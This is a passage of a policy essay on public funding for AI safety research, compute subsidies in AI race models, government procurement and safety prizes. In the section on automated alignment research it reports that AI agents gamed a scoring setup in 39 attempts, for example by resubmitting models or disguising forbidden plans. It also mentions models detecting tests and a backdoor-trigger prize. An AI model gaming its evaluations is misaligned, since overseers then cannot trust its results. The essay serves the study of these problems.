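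Research on training needs more computing time. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford have a grant to test a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers as it learns. They hope it will make the result of training easier to predict. They need to test it at a meaningful scale, because a procedure that works on a small model may fail on a large one. LawZero also has a grant and needs to train the components of its Scientist AI.

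A researcher with credits can send questions to a commercial model and study its answers, which is enough for many tests of deception or bias. Studying how the model reached an answer usually requires its internal numbers, which most frontier developers keep secret, so public computing time doesn't help if the developer refuses to share them. Kraprayoon proposes a consortium in which companies would supply access and credits, and government-funded researchers would work on problems the companies face. The companies would get early access to the results and keep full rights to sell products based on them. This arrangement might persuade developers to cooperate, but it would also give them influence over what the researchers study.

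Security research needs a large cluster of its own because commercial developers have little reason to let outsiders experiment on the data centers that serve their customers. IFP's *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025) proposes that the Defense Department build one where startups and academics can test ways of preventing the theft of AI models. IFP also wants an interpretability program as ambitious as the Human Genome Project, which could be funded through prizes and purchase commitments.

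### Buying research from AI agents

Until recently, computing time was useful only to people who had a research idea and the skill to test it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could supply both. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery, leaking private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

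For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one NVIDIA H200 chip, and a separate program scored it. All five agents could see the results and build on each other's work. They continued for up to 48 hours.

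The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each test:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model was honest 40 percent of the time and training raised that to 70 percent, the method closed half the gap to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues scored each method by the geometric mean of the shares of the gap it closed on three to five such tests, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve the model on just one of them. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

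For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had not seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

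The comparison favored the agents, which tried about 150 methods per failure, while the people had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look somewhat better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore present the result as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods for people to refine.

The cost is the most important result for a government. Each agent used about $4 an hour in AI services, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working eight hours. Training all 1,601 methods in the study, at 30 minutes each, would take about 800 chip-hours, less than one team's equal share of Voltage Park's donation.

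Monitoring caught the agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the study reported as a success, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The method depends on having a good test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes what could go wrong when people have to judge the research instead. Agents could produce convincing work that contains a serious error, human reviewers could miss it, and a developer could then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. This could happen even if no agent intended to deceive anyone. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the AI Security Institute,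 co-wrote the paper.

Cost may also rise as the failures become harder to study. Some may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, so a single experiment could take days instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect this could slow alignment research relative to capability research, where feedback is easier to get. They did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

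In a test of the approach on a more powerful model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After training on that data, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training. An outside researcher would have needed Anthropic's permission to run the experiment, because developers don't sell access to unfinished models.

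A grant program could pay for better tests as well as more computing. If a university team built a reliable test for a neglected type of failure, every developer's agents could use it to work on that failure. Much of the money for the agents would go to companies such as Anthropic, since they sell the models.

### Public money beside private money

Public grants are large compared with philanthropic funding. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of alignment research, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) is three times that.

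The Alignment Project is tiny compared with a frontier developer's budget. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), citing a securities filing, that Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue for the quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. Its operating costs were therefore about $17.6 billion, or $8 million an hour. At that rate, Anthropic spends the Alignment Project's entire budget in less than five hours. Most of those costs have nothing to do with safety, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. But if only 1 percent went to safety, that would still be about $176 million in three months, almost five times the Alignment Project's total.

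Governments can't match this spending, so they need to pay for work that developers would not do. Kraprayoon argues that companies have little reason to study how agents from different developers might fail together, because it is unclear who would be liable. Basic research on why models develop unexpected abilities is expensive and may never lead to a product. Defending against a foreign intelligence service can take years, and companies may not coordinate on it without a clear sign that someone will buy the result.

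Public money can also support researchers who are free to criticize developers and who normally publish their findings. The Alignment Project is only partly independent of developers, because OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the AI Security Institute also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers. Independent reviewers can shield the choice of projects from donors' influence, but fund managers who want another donation still have some reason to avoid offending donors.

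Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will depend on developers even more. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts its backing at up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. According to EconoTimes, £100 million of this is public money, and OpenAI and Anthropic will each provide up to £100 million in credits, access to models and other support. Credits valued at the price customers pay probably cost the developer less than their face value, and they also tie the lab's work to the donor's models. This may be a good arrangement for a lab that uses AI to study diseases, but it would be a worse one for a lab meant to find flaws in those models.

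Public computing programs are too small to add much to a race between AI developers. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would use up Voltage Park's million GPU hours in ten hours. Critics commonly object that academics would mostly use public computing to make AI more capable. This fairly describes the National AI Research Resource's priorities, since most of its goals concern discovery, training and wider use, but a researcher who uses AI to study a disease is not necessarily improving frontier models.

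A new idea can matter even if the experiment behind it was small. The Stanford optimizer might make training more predictable, but the project will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance. A frontier developer could adopt it for those reasons alone. Reviewers, like tax officials, have difficulty separating safety from capability, but they can ask about it before paying.

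Reserving part of a general program for safety would be a simple improvement. If NSF had set aside a tenth of Voltage Park's donation for alignment research, researchers would have had 100,000 chip-hours, about 125 times what Chen and colleagues needed to train all their models. That would be enough for many experiments on small models, though not enough to build a frontier model.

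## When cheaper compute makes an AI race more dangerous

Public computing programs for academics are too small to speed up the leading AI developers. A government with more money might make compute cheaper for those developers and hope that they spend some of the savings on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modeled this policy in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* and found that cheaper compute can make a disaster less or more likely, depending largely on how much harder it gets to make AI safe as its capabilities grow.

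### How the model works

Several firms race to develop a powerful AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster. Two equations describe what a firm gets for its compute:

p = B · Xp^β

s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Xp and Xs | The compute a firm uses for performance and for safety |
| p | The performance of its AI system |
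| s | Its safety, measured as the odds that it does not cause a disaster |
| B and A | How productive the firm is at performance work and at safety work |
| β and α | How strongly performance and safety respond to compute (at 0.5, four times the compute doubles the result) |
| θ | How much harder safety becomes as performance rises |

The last symbol, θ (theta), is the model's version of the safety tax. If θ is 1, raising performance by 1 percent lowers safety by about 1 percent unless the firm adds safety compute. If θ is zero, performance has no effect on safety. If θ is negative, better systems are easier to make safe.

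If s is 9, the odds are nine to one against the firm causing a disaster, so its chance of causing none is s/(1+s), or 90 percent. With two such firms, the chance that neither causes a disaster is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent.

A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a firm with a performance of 6 beats a rival with 4 in 60 percent of races. The winner collects a fixed prize, but a disaster caused by any firm destroys the prize and may cause every firm a further loss. Jensen and colleagues also try a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

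Firms in this race spend too little on safety because safety protects their rivals as much as themselves, while better performance helps them beat those rivals to the prize. Jensen's *Safety and performance with competing managers* gives an example. Two firms each earn 1 if both act safely. A risky shortcut triples a firm's payoff but has a 50 percent chance of leaving both firms with nothing. A firm that takes the shortcut alone earns 1.5 on average, and its careful rival earns 0.5. If both take it, each earns 0.75 on average. Each firm does better by taking the shortcut whatever its rival does, so both take it and end up worse off than if neither had.

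### When cheaper compute lowers safety

Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a firm multiplies both its performance compute and its safety compute by c. Its new level of safety is:

A · (cXs)^α · [B · (cXp)^β]^(−θ) = c^(α−θβ) · s

The extra safety compute multiplies safety by c^α, but the better performance divides it by c^(θβ). Safety therefore falls when θβ is larger than α, or in other words when θ > α/β. (The paper's introduction words this condition backwards, but its equations and numerical results support this version.)

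If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. In the table, two identical firms start at s = 9, and then both kinds of compute double at both firms.

| θ | Each firm's s after doubling | Chance of no disaster, with the same split | Chance of no disaster if the price halves and firms choose a new split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.7 | 84% | 83% |
| 1 | 9 | 81% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 7.6 | 78% | 79% |

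The third column holds the split between safety and performance fixed. Jensen and colleagues let firms change the split and use a computer to search for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no firm can improve on by itself. The last column solves their equations for this example, assuming that a firm loses only its chance at the prize in a disaster. When the price of compute halves, the firms buy roughly twice as much. Safety moves in the same direction as in the third column, but by less. Firms that have become safer put a larger share of their compute into performance, because further safety is worth less to them. Firms that have become less safe put a larger share into safety.

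Nobody seems to have measured θ for advanced AI, and Jensen writes that its value can't be derived from the model. The 2023 paper cites research in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew larger, but that is weak evidence about the risk of a disaster. The correlations that Ren and colleagues found between capability and safety scores suggest that θ is low or negative for some hazards and positive for others, such as biological weapons, but the developers of those models spent different amounts on safety.

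The threshold also depends on how effectively compute improves safety. If α were 0.3 and β stayed at 0.5, cheaper compute would lower safety whenever θ was above 0.6. If alignment research is mostly mathematics, α is probably low, though AI agents that run safety experiments would raise it. Agents can also do capability research, which would raise β.

### Subsidizing one firm

A government could also subsidize compute for a single firm. In the model, a large enough subsidy makes the chance of a disaster as small as the government likes, as long as a disaster makes firms lose more than just the prize. Rivals can barely compete with the subsidized firm, so it no longer needs to put most of its compute into performance and can put a great deal into safety.

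As a subsidy lowers one firm's price, safety at first gets worse unless θ is fairly low, and improves only once the subsidy becomes very large. Jensen's *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, warns that a small lead can be especially dangerous because the firm behind may cut safety to catch up.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately, but it increased the player's risk of a setback at the end. Players chose it more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. However, the researchers turned to these patterns after the data failed to support their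 preregistered hypotheses. The effect of an opponent's choice was fairly consistent, but the effect of being behind was statistically significant in only one of the two most complete analyses. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, unlike the shared disaster in the model.

The best firm to subsidize also depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues make one firm twice as productive as its rival at performance work, then halve the price of compute for one or both. When θ is moderately high, subsidizing only the leader is best because it relieves the pressure on the firm most likely to win. When θ is very high, no subsidy is better. When θ is low and any firm can cause a disaster, helping the leader is worse than helping the laggard, because both firms were willing to invest in safety and a wider gap pushes the laggard to invest less in it.

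Helping the developer that cares most about safety, as a government would probably prefer to do, can also backfire. Suppose one firm expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival does. If the government gives this careful firm cheap compute, the reckless rival cuts safety to keep up, and the careful firm may not be able to make up the difference. If the government helps the reckless firm instead, that firm is under less pressure to cut safety, and the careful one sacrifices less safety to compete. In *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, Jensen found cases in which the careful firm should pay the higher price even when it was also better at producing safety, a result Jensen called counterintuitive.

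Subsidizing a careful firm improves safety if its rival believes that safety is trivially easy, but only in the version of the model where the winner alone can cause a disaster. When the firms differ only somewhat in how easy they think safety is, the subsidy often reduces safety.

All these results come from solving the model for many combinations of values, so they are regularities rather than proofs.

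### What the model leaves out

Because the prize in the model is fixed, a firm with no serious rival has little reason to improve its system. A real developer could earn more from a more capable system, so it might spend a huge subsidy on performance even after its competitors had fallen far behind. This possibility weakens the best argument for backing a single firm.

The number of firms is also fixed, although cheaper compute could attract new ones. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that more competitors make the race more dangerous. In its main scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Gan took the 75 percent figure from a forecasting group's worked example and assumed many of the other inputs, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the exact numbers.

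Firms in the newer model can't leave the race either, and those that are behind always have a reason to keep competing. In an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a firm that knows it can't win drops out, and only the most capable firm can cause a disaster. A subsidy that drove out a reckless competitor could then make everyone safer. Jensen thinks this difference may explain why helping careful firms so often backfires in the newer model.

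In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a different condition under which extra resources are harmful. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk reverses at a critical number of firms. Below that number, firms expect to gain from AGI; above it, they expect to lose on average but race anyway, because a rival's disaster would hurt them even if they stayed out. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A government following this advice would need to know how close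 the industry was to the critical number, which may be as hard to measure as θ.

Jensen and colleagues also assume that every firm knows its rivals' abilities and beliefs, and that all firms choose once, at the same time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a steady rate, and danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is great enough, the firms slow down without government forcing them to. Faster progress in safety makes this restraint easier, which supports paying for safety research. But even when safety advances almost as fast as AI possibly can, an all-out race is still possible at some levels of danger. Restraint is also harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger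 lead before its rival responds.

The most important assumption for a subsidy is that a firm can use its compute for either safety research or performance. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper to the race model, Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool." If a developer already uses 5,000 chips for safety research and the government gives it another 5,000 for safety only, it could run its existing safety work on the new chips and move its own 5,000 to performance. The developer would have met the condition, but it would be doing no more safety research than before, and its next model would be more capable.

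Serving customers is a third use of compute, which the 2023 model omits. In one of Gan's scenarios, a developer moves compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. More safety therefore need not reduce performance, although the developer would have less compute for serving customers.

### Paying only for safety

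A subsidy tied to safety lowers the price of safety compute but not performance compute. In the example with two identical firms and θ at 1.5, halving the price of all compute reduces the chance of avoiding a disaster from 81 to 79 percent, while halving the price of safety compute alone raises it to 84 percent. The chance would rise to 86 percent if the firms doubled their safety compute and changed nothing else, but they respond to the subsidy by also buying about 11 percent more performance compute.

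This response is known as risk compensation, as when a cyclist rides faster because of a helmet. It also occurs in Gan's race model. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and developers kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But developers speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tested, the faster pace canceled 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

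*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by the research group Modeling Cooperation, describes a related model, also by Trager and colleagues, in which competition can even cancel out a small safety improvement entirely. The improvement is more likely to last when firms have already pushed performance as far as is practical, because they can't easily trade the added safety for more performance. Safety research may therefore help most when developers care little about safety. The group considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would increase the total risk in practice. A subsidy for safety work alone thus seems more likely to be wasted than to do harm, which can't be said of cheap compute in general.

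*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. The discount would reward the result, so the government would not have to track what each chip was doing. It would work only if the audit measured safety separately from capability, which many benchmarks don't do.

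## Government purchasing: safety standards, advance commitments and prizes

A government can also reward safety through what it buys. Agencies already buy AI, and they can refuse to buy it from a developer that doesn't meet a safety standard. They can also promise to buy something that nobody makes yet.

### Buying what other customers ignore

In 1956 Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9, but its safety campaign gave it no advantage over Chevrolet. Arbel contrasts Ford with Volvo, which made the three-point belt standard in 1959 and built a reputation on it. Some customers will therefore pay for safety, but a seat belt protects the person who buys it. Customers have less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help criminals, because the refusal mostly protects strangers.

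A large buyer can lead manufacturers to add a feature to the products they sell to everyone, because designing a feature usually costs far more than adding it to one more unit. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met the new Energy Star standard, which required an idle computer to drop to 30 watts or less. Manufacturers had little reason to keep a second, less efficient product line for other customers, and by the end of the decade most new computers and monitors qualified. The order was not the only cause, since manufacturers could borrow power-saving technology from laptops at little cost. The savings were also smaller than the label implied, because many offices turned the feature off.

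The Defense Department's cybersecurity certification costs suppliers much more. Contractors that hold sensitive military information must meet 110 security requirements. For years they could declare their own compliance, but in 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not following the rules consistently. In November 2025 the department began phasing a certification requirement into new contracts. It estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000, not counting the security measures themselves. Per year, that is 7 percent of revenue for a supplier with $500,000 in annual military sales and less than 0.1 percent for one with $50 million. It is too early to tell whether certification has reduced theft of military information.

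A bill of that size would be trivial for a frontier developer, though it might matter to a startup. Writing the standard is the harder problem. Energy Star needed only a watt meter, and the cybersecurity program had an existing list of requirements, but AI has no accepted measure or list of requirements for most of the dangers that worry safety researchers.

### What federal contracts ask for

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued one memorandum on how agencies use AI and another on how they buy it. In December 2025, it added guidance on how language models should behave. Separately, cloud services need approval under a security program called FedRAMP before agencies can use them widely.

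| Rule | Main requirements | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum on using AI | Agencies test "high-impact" systems before use, monitor them and keep people in charge | Indirect: it covers harm from the agency's own use |
| Memorandum on buying AI | Contracts protect government data and avoid dependence on one supplier | Almost none |
| Guidance on model behavior | Models are truthful and ideologically neutral, and suppliers provide documentation | Slight: the documents may report tests for dangerous abilities, but the model doesn't have to pass any |
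| FedRAMP | Cloud services meet a list of security controls | Indirect: it protects against intruders, but not against the model itself |

An agency that uses a model to sort letters therefore doesn't have to ask whether the same model could help someone design a virus. The two April memoranda also exclude AI that is part of a national security system. Agencies could add stricter terms themselves, but GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that they were missing chances to identify good contract terms, such as testing requirements, and reuse them in later purchases.

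### How much the government buys

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, or about $2.9 billion a year. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if all the federal money had gone to Anthropic, it would have been about 4 percent of the company's annual revenue at that pace. The actual share for any frontier developer is probably much lower, because the money also goes to consultants, defense contractors and other software companies.

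The estimate depends heavily on what counts as AI. GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) gives $5.6 billion over three fiscal years, or about $1.9 billion a year, more than four times the annual rate that Denford and colleagues' method gave for January 2022 to September 2023. If their newer count is too low by the same factor, federal spending would be about $13 billion a year, which is still less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue and is divided among many suppliers.

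Federal AI purchasing could grow quickly, since the contracts would be worth $91.8 billion if agencies placed every order the contracts allow. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9 percent of that amount, so it holds most of the government's leverage over AI suppliers. Civilian agencies use more AI than one would expect from their spending. According to BP3, a company that sells automation services, the General Services Administration launched a platform in August 2025 that gives agencies leading commercial models for free. Agencies can't threaten to withhold payment for free models, although developers may still value having their models on the platform.

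### Anthropic and the Department of War

The government can have more power over a leading developer than its spending suggests. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That is at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In early 2026 the department used its position as a customer to threaten far more than the amount it was spending.

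The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only written terms, because Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use.

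In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract to buy AI, a purchasing standard that required suppliers to give up their own limits on use.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also said that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said that military decisions belonged to the department, and offered to help it move to a supplier without these limits if it wanted one.

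The department answered that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a war. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems and keep such a veto.

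Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk," a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

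The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic more than the loss of its own agreement did. The company told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Even $2 billion would be 20 times the agreement's maximum annual payment. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The measures also threatened companies that build on Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports that the design company Figma warned investors that it might lose government sales. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its own prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule.

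Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Lin cited unrebutted evidence that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the department had deployed it. Michael also kept negotiating after the formal designation, writing to Amodei on March 4 that "we are very close here."

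The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

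Whatever the courts decide, the department doesn't have to buy Claude. MeriTalk reports that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June. But NASA and the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April, according to news reports that Lin cites.

The dispute changed who supplied the department, but Anthropic kept its two limits. A government that wanted safer AI could use the same methods for the opposite purpose. One developer might again refuse and a competitor take the contract, which would still be useful if the competitor met the standard. But most of the government's power came from telling other companies not to deal with Anthropic, and Lin ruled that the law Hegseth cited did not authorize this. Without such a ban, a safety standard would influence developers only through the government's own purchases. An administration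 can also reverse a purchasing rule as easily as Hegseth introduced one.

### The AI Safety Charter

Arbel cites the dispute as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to the largest developers, and proposes using such purchasing as a reward. Under an "AI Safety Charter," companies that demonstrated leadership in safety would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance, and access to government data for safety research.

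Priority in purchasing is probably worth little to a frontier developer, because only a small share of its revenue comes from the government. Faster clearance could be worth more, especially to a new company. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received clearance to support classified projects. A company that got the same clearance in six months could compete for that work a year earlier. But officials might save the time by checking less carefully, and a good record in alignment research doesn't show that a company can keep out spies.

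The charter also does not specify who decides what counts as leadership in safety. Anthropic considered its limits on surveillance and weapons to be safety measures, while Hegseth considered them a danger to troops. If officials could grant and withdraw charter status at will, a developer might try harder to please them than to reduce risk. Congress could lessen this problem by writing the criteria into law, but it would first need ones that officials could check.

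Arbel also proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organizations a year and a public safety leaderboard, to add prestige to these material benefits. The model is the Baldrige Award for quality in American business, which carries no cash. An analysis commissioned by the agency that runs the award put its benefits at about 820 times its costs. Arbel also cites a workplace safety program whose members have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages, though workplaces that are already safe are the most likely to join.

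Arbel says prestige is harder to game than a tax credit because a company can't consistently fake the achievement needed to top a leaderboard. That may be true of a medal awarded by experts, but it is less true of a leaderboard because scores on many safety tests rise with capability.

### Paying for results

Grants are push funding, which pays for research in advance. Prizes and advance market commitments are pull funding, which pays only for results. A prize pays cash for a result, while an advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a set quantity of a product that does not yet exist, if it meets a specification.

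Suppose a safety device would cost $100 million to develop and has a 25 percent chance of working. A company that only wants to break even on average needs a reward of $400 million, since 0.25 × $400 million = $100 million. If the government pays $60 million of the cost in advance, the company risks only $40 million and needs a reward of $160 million. The government's average cost is the same either way:

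pull funding only: 0.25 × $400 million = $100 million

push and pull: $60 million + 0.25 × $160 million = $100 million

With the mixture, the government loses $60 million if the device fails, but more companies can afford to try. Pull funding is most useful when the government can't tell which company is likely to succeed, because companies that expect to fail have a reason to stay out.

In 2007, according to Stan's *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, governments and philanthropists promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which was killing hundreds of thousands of people a year, many in countries too poor to attract manufacturers. Companies that joined agreed to supply poor countries for years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the fund added $3.50 to the price of early doses. By 2011 Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline had qualifying vaccines and contracts to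 produce them on a large scale. Stan says the commitment made the vaccines available about five years earlier and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. But American doctors had been using an earlier pneumococcal vaccine since 2000, so the commitment mainly paid companies to adapt and manufacture a product that scientists already knew how to make.

Frontier, a $925 million fund launched in 2022, is a more speculative example. It promises to buy the removal of carbon dioxide from the air, on which the world had previously spent only about $30 million. Buyers can count tons of carbon, although measuring them can be difficult. Removed carbon has no natural customer, so demand may disappear when the fund's money runs out. Frontier hopes that governments will have created a lasting market by the 2030s, and Stan expects the industry to need billions more before then.

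Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid-19 vaccines, made purchase commitments to several companies at once. In July 2020, the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators allowed the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Unlike the runner-up for a single prize, a company with such an order still had a customer if a competitor finished first. The program also paid much of Moderna's development cost, a form of push funding.

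All three buyers could describe what they wanted without having to know in advance how a company would make it. Vaccine buyers could also rely on clinical trials and regulators to check that they had received what they wanted.

### Which safety goals a buyer can specify

In *AI safety prizes* (2026), Oscar Delaney thinks prizes suit AI safety problems where the winner is hard to predict, the solution is easy to verify, and publicity attracts talent, as it did for the Pentagon's self-driving car contests.

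| Goal | What a buyer could specify | Delaney's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that verify how data centers use AI chips | A working prototype, or a number of devices at a given cost and quality | Probably the most promising |
| AI control, which limits the harm a misaligned model can do | A weak model that catches a strong one's malicious actions with a set reliability and compute budget | Somewhere in between |
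| Interpretability | A specific discovery, such as the hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave | Suitable for some problems, though methods change fast |
| Solved alignment | The agreement of a diverse panel of experts | Too hard to specify technically |
| AI policy | No objective test | Probably a poor fit |

Delaney's main example of a verification device is one that data-center owners could install to let their chips run finished AI models but not train new ones. A buyer could promise to purchase 10,000 of these devices at a fixed price if they blocked training and did not slow permitted work too much. Engineers could measure the slowdown directly. To check the blocking, the buyer would have to pay experts to try to defeat the device, since a government or company that wanted to cheat would do the same.

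Such a device is more like carbon removal than a vaccine, because few data-center owners would want one for their own benefit. A purchase commitment could get the first devices built, but lasting demand would probably require a law or a treaty.

Nobody can write a comparable specification for solved alignment. A model could pass every available test because it was safe, because the tests missed the dangerous behavior, or because it detected that it was being tested. Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars that would pay out only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed, with high certainty, that someone had solved the problem. But progress will probably come in many small steps, which a single prize at the end would reward poorly. The *TASTE* study of safety proposals found that researchers also disagree about much smaller questions.

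Narrower prizes avoid some of this difficulty. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered about $50,000 for finding a trigger that Jane Street had hidden in an open model. The organizers knew the answer, so they could check every entry. But developers don't know what is hidden in their own models, and a method that finds a planted trigger may miss a flaw that arose during ordinary training.

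Competitors may satisfy the wording of any precise rule without solving the problem. AI agents make this more likely because they can produce entries cheaply, and some cheated in the Anthropic experiment on automated alignment research even with no money at stake. A prize for AI control would therefore need secret tests that change between rounds.

Prizes also discourage sharing, because a team that publishes a failed approach saves its competitors from trying it. Delaney suggests smaller awards for partial results and informative failures, provided the winners publish them. That would make a prize more like a series of grants paid after the work is done, and would require more judging.

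Delaney sees another advantage of paying later, which is that a donor whose investments are growing quickly could fund a much larger prize in a few years than a grant today, and by then AI might help with the judging. At 15 percent a year, money doubles in about five years. But a reader pointed out that researchers who expect the same return will value the later prize no more than the earlier grant, so the donor gains only by earning a higher return than the researchers could. Judges also can't count on AI yet, given how poorly models did in the *TASTE* study.

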